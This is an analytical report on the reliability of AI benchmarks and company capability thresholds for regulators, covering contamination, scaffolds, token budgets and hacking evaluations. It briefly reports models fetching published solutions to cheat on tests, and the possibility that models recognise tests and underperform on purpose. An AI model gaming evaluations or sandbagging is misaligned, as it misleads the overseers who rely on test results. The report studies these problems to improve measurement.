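Models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and a small amount is enough to change a ranking. Suppose the model that solves 60 of 100 tasks had seen 20 of the 100 in training and now gets all 20 right. It would still solve 60% of the other 80, so its score would rise to 68, above the rival's 66, although its ability hadn't changed.

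Bean and colleagues say that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, on which scores fall significantly when researchers substitute new questions of the same kind. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its questions, if they keep choosing methods that raise its score.

A model may also have had more practice than its rivals at a particular type of task. Researchers using a method called train-before-test give every model the same practice on a task before comparing scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings often vary a great deal across related tasks, and that this training brings them closer together. The paper also reports a similar effect from practice that doesn't require a set of training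 examples. After that practice, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, were much more alike than before.

So some of the disagreement between similar tests comes from unequal practice and would disappear if every model had the same practice. Which score a regulator should use depends on the danger. The score after practice is more relevant for a model that criminals can download and retrain, while the original score may be a better guide for a product that people can only use as sold.

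Benchmark developers usually protect against contamination by keeping some of the tasks secret. This is a problem in a legal dispute, because a company that cannot see the tasks cannot check whether they are sound.

### Faulty and saturated tests

Many benchmark tasks are flawed. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and had an automated checker look up 998 of them. It found the official answer wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. The error rate across all the questions would be lower, because the researchers checked only suspicious ones. Mantell and Stewart report similar problems with whole benchmarks. Of the eight that Epoch AI had just reviewed, it judged one sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

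The low agreement between CTI-Bench and AthenaBench came largely from differences in grading. One rule gives partial credit, while another counts an answer only as right or wrong. The graders also treat aliases differently. Hacking groups often have several names, and a model loses points if it uses a name the grader doesn't accept, so the ranking can depend on which names each model uses. The next section covers many other testing choices that affect scores.

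Some benchmarks include impossible tasks, so a raw score can understate a model's ability. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn 898 real software flaws into attacks that let them run any code they like, but it estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, which raises a raw score of 60% to about 92%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer separate them. This happens quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI named ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, as one of the new tests that could still show large gaps between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released later that year, reported that the model scored 100%. If a rival also scores 100%, the test gives no reason to restrict one model but not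 the other. The scores would still show that both can write serious exploits, so a saturated test can be evidence that models are dangerous long after it has stopped showing which is more dangerous.

### Selective reporting

Developers publish many of the scores for their own models and choose which tests to include. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good competitor on ten benchmarks. By luck alone, its model will come out ahead on about five. If the company publishes only those five, its model will look better than the competitor even though every score is accurate.

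Independent testers can reduce this problem. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects results from outside leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. But its cybersecurity comparison had to rely more on the companies. Several of its benchmarks are OpenAI's internal tests, another was created by Anthropic's researchers, and the security firm XBOW supplied results from a private test whose details Epoch AI could not confirm.

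Official testers also publish incomplete results. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the institute did not publish the average number of steps completed, so Epoch AI had to leave this result out. Including it would probably have increased Mythos's lead.

### How a combined index works

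Each benchmark has its own faults, but these might cancel out when many benchmarks are combined. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the index's method, traces it to "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", a paper by Ho and colleagues.

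The usual form of the theory gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one a difficulty of 160, each with a slope of 0.1. These are the scores to expect:

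| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

The step from 160 to 170 adds only 7 points on the easy benchmark but 23 on the hard one. This is how the method accounts for tests that are close to saturation. Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, but Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model.

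The method makes better use of the evidence than a simple average, but it assumes that one number can describe a model. This assumption has some support. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.4, so much of the variation may reflect the gap between weak and strong models. A regulator usually has to compare two or three strong models, whose order can depend on the remaining variation.

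Two of the leading models of 2026 ranked differently depending on which benchmarks were counted. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on a version that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

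A lead of 2 points is also small compared with the index's margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for two earlier models, OpenAI's o1 (140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3), overlap although their central scores are 2 points apart. Scores can also change. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 instead of 164, presumably because of new test results.

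### When majority ranking runs in a circle

An index has a further difficulty that better data would not remove. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, take three benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model Y | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Model Z | 70 | 80 | 90 |

X beats Y on mathematics and hacking, Y beats Z on mathematics and coding, and Z beats X on coding and hacking. Each model loses to another on two of the three benchmarks, so no model beats both of the others on a majority of benchmarks. Political theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who found it in elections.

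A simple average doesn't separate the three models, since each averages 80. If hacking counts for half the total and the other two benchmarks for a quarter each, Z wins with 82.5. X wins if mathematics counts for half instead, and Y wins if coding does. Dropping the hacking benchmark also makes Y win, though it doesn't look like a choice of weights. Item response theory estimates some of the weights from the data, but people still decide which benchmarks to include, and an index with twenty coding tests and two hacking tests mostly measures coding.

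Three general comparisons in November 2026 disagreed in this way. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the Artificial Analysis index ranked Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65. Epoch AI's index put it roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but described it as bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expected the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for investors, but a regulator would choose different fields.

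One answer is to publish several rankings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) looked for the smallest set of rankings that would represent 95% of its data. One ranking was enough at the loosest settings, but stricter settings needed three to five, covering such narrow subjects as technical accuracy in Turkish and creative writing in Portuguese. If a government adopts a single official list, that list will misrepresent some users and tasks.

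### Training compute and perplexity

California and the EU avoid choosing tasks by using a measure of the computing power that went into training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that such laws are based on the assumption that more capable models come from larger pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This measure also doesn't account for improvements in efficiency, which let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power.

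In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that takes efficiency into account, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

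OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only when they could monitor their models well enough.

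The measure requires no graders, and loss can keep falling after models score 100% on every benchmark. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it a good candidate for one such measure. The article also quoted a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thought the measure much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

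Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out figures from the post for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

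| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has by far the best loss but ranks third on the index. Of the six pairs of models, three are in the same order on both measures, two are in opposite orders, and one is tied on loss. Tau is therefore (3 − 2) / 6, or about 0.17.

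Kaplan's evidence has a weakness of its own. Anthropic's index includes the company's internal benchmarks, and Anthropic published the figures in its earlier reports only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's analysis of those figures, had to read the values off it. But *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* independently supports the main point. In it, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download, all trained to reason before answering. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones still scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models were improving. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

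Kaplan also objected that developers could change the number through the way they train a model or format the test, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Because each company measures loss on its own code, a regulator cannot compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's. That would require an outside tester with one private set of text and access to the models as they were before the later stages of training.

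Neither computing power nor perplexity can distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards.

### When an overall index is the wrong evidence

An overall index is reasonable evidence of general progress. A regulator can use it to decide which models are strong enough to test more closely and which rivals to compare them with. The index can also show that a company has fallen far behind, since gaps of 20 or 30 points are much larger than the errors described above.

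An overall index is the wrong evidence when the danger depends on a narrow skill. A small model trained specially on virology or hacking might have a modest overall score and still be the most dangerous model for that purpose. A high overall score can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's overall index partly because of its record in mathematics, and a regulator worried about attacks on software would learn little from that. Even a cybersecurity index may be too broad, since Epoch AI's mostly measures exploits and gives little information about finding flaws.

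A specialised index can also help estimate how soon a substitute for a restricted model will be available, which matters more than which model ranks first. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, restricting a closed model that leads in hacking delays public access to similar abilities by about half a year. The delay could be longer, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of downloadable models train more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

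## How much does a model's score depend on how it is tested?

In December 2025, two tests of the same pair of Anthropic models disagreed about which was better. Both used CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that gives a model the code from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, with their own agent software, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted runs that used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programmers. HAL's pages on *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* list the scores:

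| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. The older model's lead in CORE-Agent is four tasks, which could be luck. At its high reasoning setting, the older model also scored only 42% there. The newer model's lead in Claude Code is 16 tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. A regulator who had seen only the CORE-Agent results would have thought the two models were about equal.

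### Agent software and prompts

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools. The software that runs it is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, and shortens the conversation when it grows too long for the model to process at once.

Small details of a scaffold can change a model's score by many points. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model got stuck raised the number of programming tasks it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's account of the reversal, suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but may have held back stronger ones.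 Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of company hosting a model can also change its score.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a case in which adding one search tool reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5, a Chinese model.

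Most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed, while switching models changed it on 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

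These averages can hide a large effect on one model. In Liu and Han's tests, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one model, on a larger set of tasks. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one of them. Liu and Han traced the lower score mainly to a limit on the length of each response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

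The evaluation group METR got a very different result from HAL's with the same model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's own simple scaffold. Claude Code came out ahead in only 50.7% of resampled data sets. METR's tasks were different from HAL's, but this suggests that CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5 unusually badly, and that a competent general scaffold is usually good enough.

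A longer test does not cure a bad match between model and scaffold. Let *M* be the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, *I* the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and *s* the number of scaffolds in the test. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

*M* / (*M* + *I* / *s*)

If *M* and *I* are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to HAL's nine benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. The reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. A regulator can therefore rank finished products with some confidence by testing each in one set-up,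 but needs several scaffolds to rank the underlying models.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One laboratory can therefore report 10% for the model and another 65%, and both can be right. Researchers call these two figures pass@1 and pass@10.

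Nobody can convert one figure into the other from the average alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. Each of these models averages 10% on a single attempt:

| How the 10% average comes about | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The model has a 10% chance on every task | 65% |
| It has a 20% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest | 45% |
| It always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the rest | 10% |

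The number of attempts allowed per task can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first model leads by 40% to 30% with one attempt, but the second leads by 97% to 40% with ten.

Which score matters depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone attacking a computer can try ten exploits and see which one works, so the ten-attempt score is a better measure of the danger. A patient who gets ten different medical answers may not be able to tell which one is right.

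The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much it helps models to be told whether their answers are correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, running each task five times with this feedback and five times without. The models could resubmit answers within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 points without. Splitting the same total budget into ten fresh attempts raised the average score on that exam from 42% to 61%, but on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%.

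### Token and time budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before the test stops, and it can greatly affect scores on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that the leading models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

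These budgets are affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22.

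Outside hacking, the gains vary. McFadyen and her colleagues compared the budget that testers usually allow with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
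| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gains differed widely between models. The programming gains are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when it started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, METR's estimate for the model barely changed.

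Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose with the budget. On BOTS, a test of defensive investigation, runs that spent more did not reliably score higher. One benchmark of each kind is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a regulator who tests both skills on a small budget could underestimate a model's potential harm while estimating its benefit fairly accurately.

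A small token budget underestimates the strongest models the most, because long tasks need more tokens and only strong models can finish them. AISI found that one recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, while older models gained less. Two models that score the same with a small budget may therefore score very differently with a large one. Until about November 2025, according to AISI, many models stopped improving early in a run, so older tests with small budgets underestimated models less.

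### Extra training and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one kind of work. It can teach a model a skill, or just how to use a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when tested in another. HAL's researchers suspect that something similar helps explain the CORE-Bench reversal, since Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code.

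Criminals can fine-tune a downloadable model, so testers should fine-tune it too. Testers need the maker's permission to fine-tune a closed model, so a comparison of the two kinds may use scores from a downloadable model that was fine-tuned and a closed model that wasn't.

Benchmarks usually count a refusal as a failure, so a model's safeguards can also lower its score, as Fable 5's did on Anthropic's hacking tests. In their evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, UK AISI and CAISI noted that the public versions of the comparison models have safeguards enabled. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether a comparison measures what the models can do or what the public can get from them.

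### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so under those conditions, as long as it did the work itself. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs they fetched the published solution. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. METR used an automated scanner to look for cheating and had a person review whatever it flagged.

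A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, refused, had a poor scaffold, or been unlucky. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that solves it in 26% of attempts has a 5% chance. Every model except Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts at the UK institute's Cooling Tower test, but some of those models could still have a modest chance of solving it.

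Sometimes a test records a failure when the model succeeded. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined HAL's results on a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service. HAL's general-purpose scaffold appeared to score 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark. But the general scaffold often ended conversations in a way that never started the grader, so HAL graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the gap disappeared. Much of the correction came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the airline's database unchanged, but the general scaffold's score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change to the database. HAL has confirmed the error. Hardy and his colleagues included this benchmark among their nine, so faulty grading may account for some of the scaffold effects they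 found.

Grading faults can lower the best models' scores the most. When HAL's researchers checked Opus 4.5's failures on CORE-Bench by hand, they found that the automatic grader had rejected valid answers, often because the model had solved the task in an unexpected way. After they corrected for these and for one impossible task, its score rose from 78% to 95%. Weaker models had rarely got far enough to expose the faults. HAL lists a hand-corrected score only for this run, so the 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in its table.

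A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, and could perform worse on purpose. Models sometimes fail to recognise a test, too. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes ended fully automated tests by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. In either case, the score may be a poor guide to what the model does in real use, and repeating the same test won't reveal the problem.

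It is easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that no other model can. Testers can prove the ability by getting the model to succeed. To show that it is unique, they need every rival to fail, and those failures are convincing only if they tried hard to make the rivals succeed. The US official who said that competing models had not surpassed the bar set by Mythos was making this harder kind of claim. Anthropic's reply that GPT-5.5 and others could reproduce Amazon's results needed only one genuine success from each model, although one success doesn't show how reliably an attacker could repeat it.

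### Developers' scores and outside tests

Developers often compare their models with rivals they have not tested themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports on 40 models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. They reran the rivals under a single set-up in only eight. Eight reports included at least one test by a third party.

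A model's score on a simple test may depend little on how the test is run. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely. A question-and-answer test needs no agent software, so its set-up can vary less.

Agent tests can produce larger disagreements. The developer of GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had written. The developer and CAISI used different tasks, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either ran its test badly. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, it first reproduced the developer's GPQA score to check that it had configured the model correctly. This check is sensible,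 but it can't show whether the agent software suits the model.

### Equal set-ups or the best set-up for each model

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same set-up or to find the best set-up for each. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) began with the first approach, testing nine models on nine benchmarks through one shared system, with 21,730 runs in all. The argument for this approach is that if only the model changes, any difference in the scores must come from the model.

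The CORE-Bench reversal is a problem for this argument. In each comparison, the two models used the same scaffold, but the comparisons disagreed about which model was better. When each model used its best scaffold, Opus 4.5 led by 78% to 51%. HAL's researchers responded by looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

Equal budgets are also hard to define. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, although their success rates differed by at most 8 points. The same token limit could stop one scaffold early and leave the other with many tokens unused.

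A standard set-up is still useful for tracking progress. AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for this purpose, even though it knows that they understate what models can do. Without the limit, the leading models solve so many of its tasks that it can't calculate their time horizons. McFadyen and her colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget, and doing so across a wide range of budgets, to show how the models rank at each level and whether their scores are still rising.

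Best-effort testing can mislead if testers put more effort into one model than another. Suppose two models would both score 60% in well-tuned scaffolds, but testers spend a month on the one they suspect and an afternoon on the other. The first scores 60% and the second 45%, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in effort. Developers know their own models better than outsiders do, but they may be less keen to find every dangerous ability than to get high scores in a sales comparison.

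*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum proposal, would have outside auditors test a model with both a standard set-up and the company's own tools, and report both scores. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should look for the set-up in which it performs best, since attackers will do the same. If the regulator wants to claim that the model is more dangerous than its rivals, it has to give the rivals the same chance to do well, by spending similar staff time and money on adapting the scaffold software to each model, even if the resulting scaffolds differ.

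A fair comparison also needs several things that a published score rarely includes:

- the same tasks and the same version of the grader for every model, with the share of runs that it actually graded, as Liu recommends
- scores at several budgets, up to the same limit, in both tokens and money
- the result of every attempt at every task, so that others can calculate success for one attempt or ten
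- the same internet access, and safeguards either on or off for all the models
- at least one rerun with nothing changed, to show how much scores move by chance
- a human check of some successes for cheating and some failures for technical faults.

If testers try ten scaffolds and keep the highest score, part of that score is luck, and that part is likely to grow as they try more scaffolds. They can correct for this by using one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and another to measure the model.

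## How do AI companies decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

A company deciding whether its own model is dangerous compares it with a written description of an ability, so it can mostly avoid the problem of testing rivals' models fairly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of such descriptions and promised extra safeguards for models that fit them. In the best-known cases so far, however, the company acted without having established that its model fit any of the descriptions.

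### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Companies usually work backwards from the most severe harms, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report. They use past disasters as a guide, including NotPetya, malicious software that crippled companies around the world in 2017. They also identify the tools, skills and resources an attacker would need. A threshold can then describe a model that supplies whatever the attacker lacks.

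The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

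Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of these kinds. The other two cover AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage could be catastrophic, and AI that automates research.

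None of the four covers hacking. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly because of their hacking ability, so it could not have pointed to a line in Anthropic's own policy that they had crossed. The three companies' rules for hacking compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | High and Critical, as described above | The minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took steps to prevent it | No threshold for hacking |
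| Evidence | Test results and expert assessments | Early-warning tests, then a broader analysis of abilities and risks | For its other thresholds, test results and a written argument about the risk |
| Who decides | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company, using its own judgment | For its other thresholds, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
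| What follows | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Extra safeguards and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | For its other thresholds, planned safeguards and published risk reports |

The companies make all of these decisions internally. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that Google still has little external accountability.

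These descriptions are absolute, but words such as "well-defended" and "meaningfully" leave a lot to interpretation, so two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model had reached High.

In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, because its most accurate tests kept changing. It replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is reasonable given how quickly models outgrow benchmarks, but outsiders will find a written argument harder to check than a pass mark.

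### When rivals' models count

Under their frameworks, companies consider rivals mainly when deciding what to do about a dangerous model. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Such a release could change how strong OpenAI's safeguards had to be, but not whether its own model had reached the High threshold. Google also considers other companies' models when it judges the risk left after safeguards.

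Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it loses its lead.
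- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay its own models until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitment to delay while in the lead therefore requires the kind of ranking that the threshold avoids. In November 2026, Epoch AI's general index put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless Anthropic knows that its rivals' unreleased models are much weaker than its own, it will struggle to find clear evidence of a lead, and the commitment will have no effect.

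Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little risk because other companies' systems already pose much of the danger. If it relies on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other systems. If it keeps that promise, a regulator can consider the model's absolute risk separately from the comparison.

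These clauses are fairly new. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that, until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. A regulator that borrowed one of its thresholds would still have to decide what should happen to a model that crossed it.

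### Precaution without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, the first time it had applied them without proof that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model could go on sale with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. A model that had passed one needed ASL-3, which included stricter filters on what the model would answer and better protection against theft.

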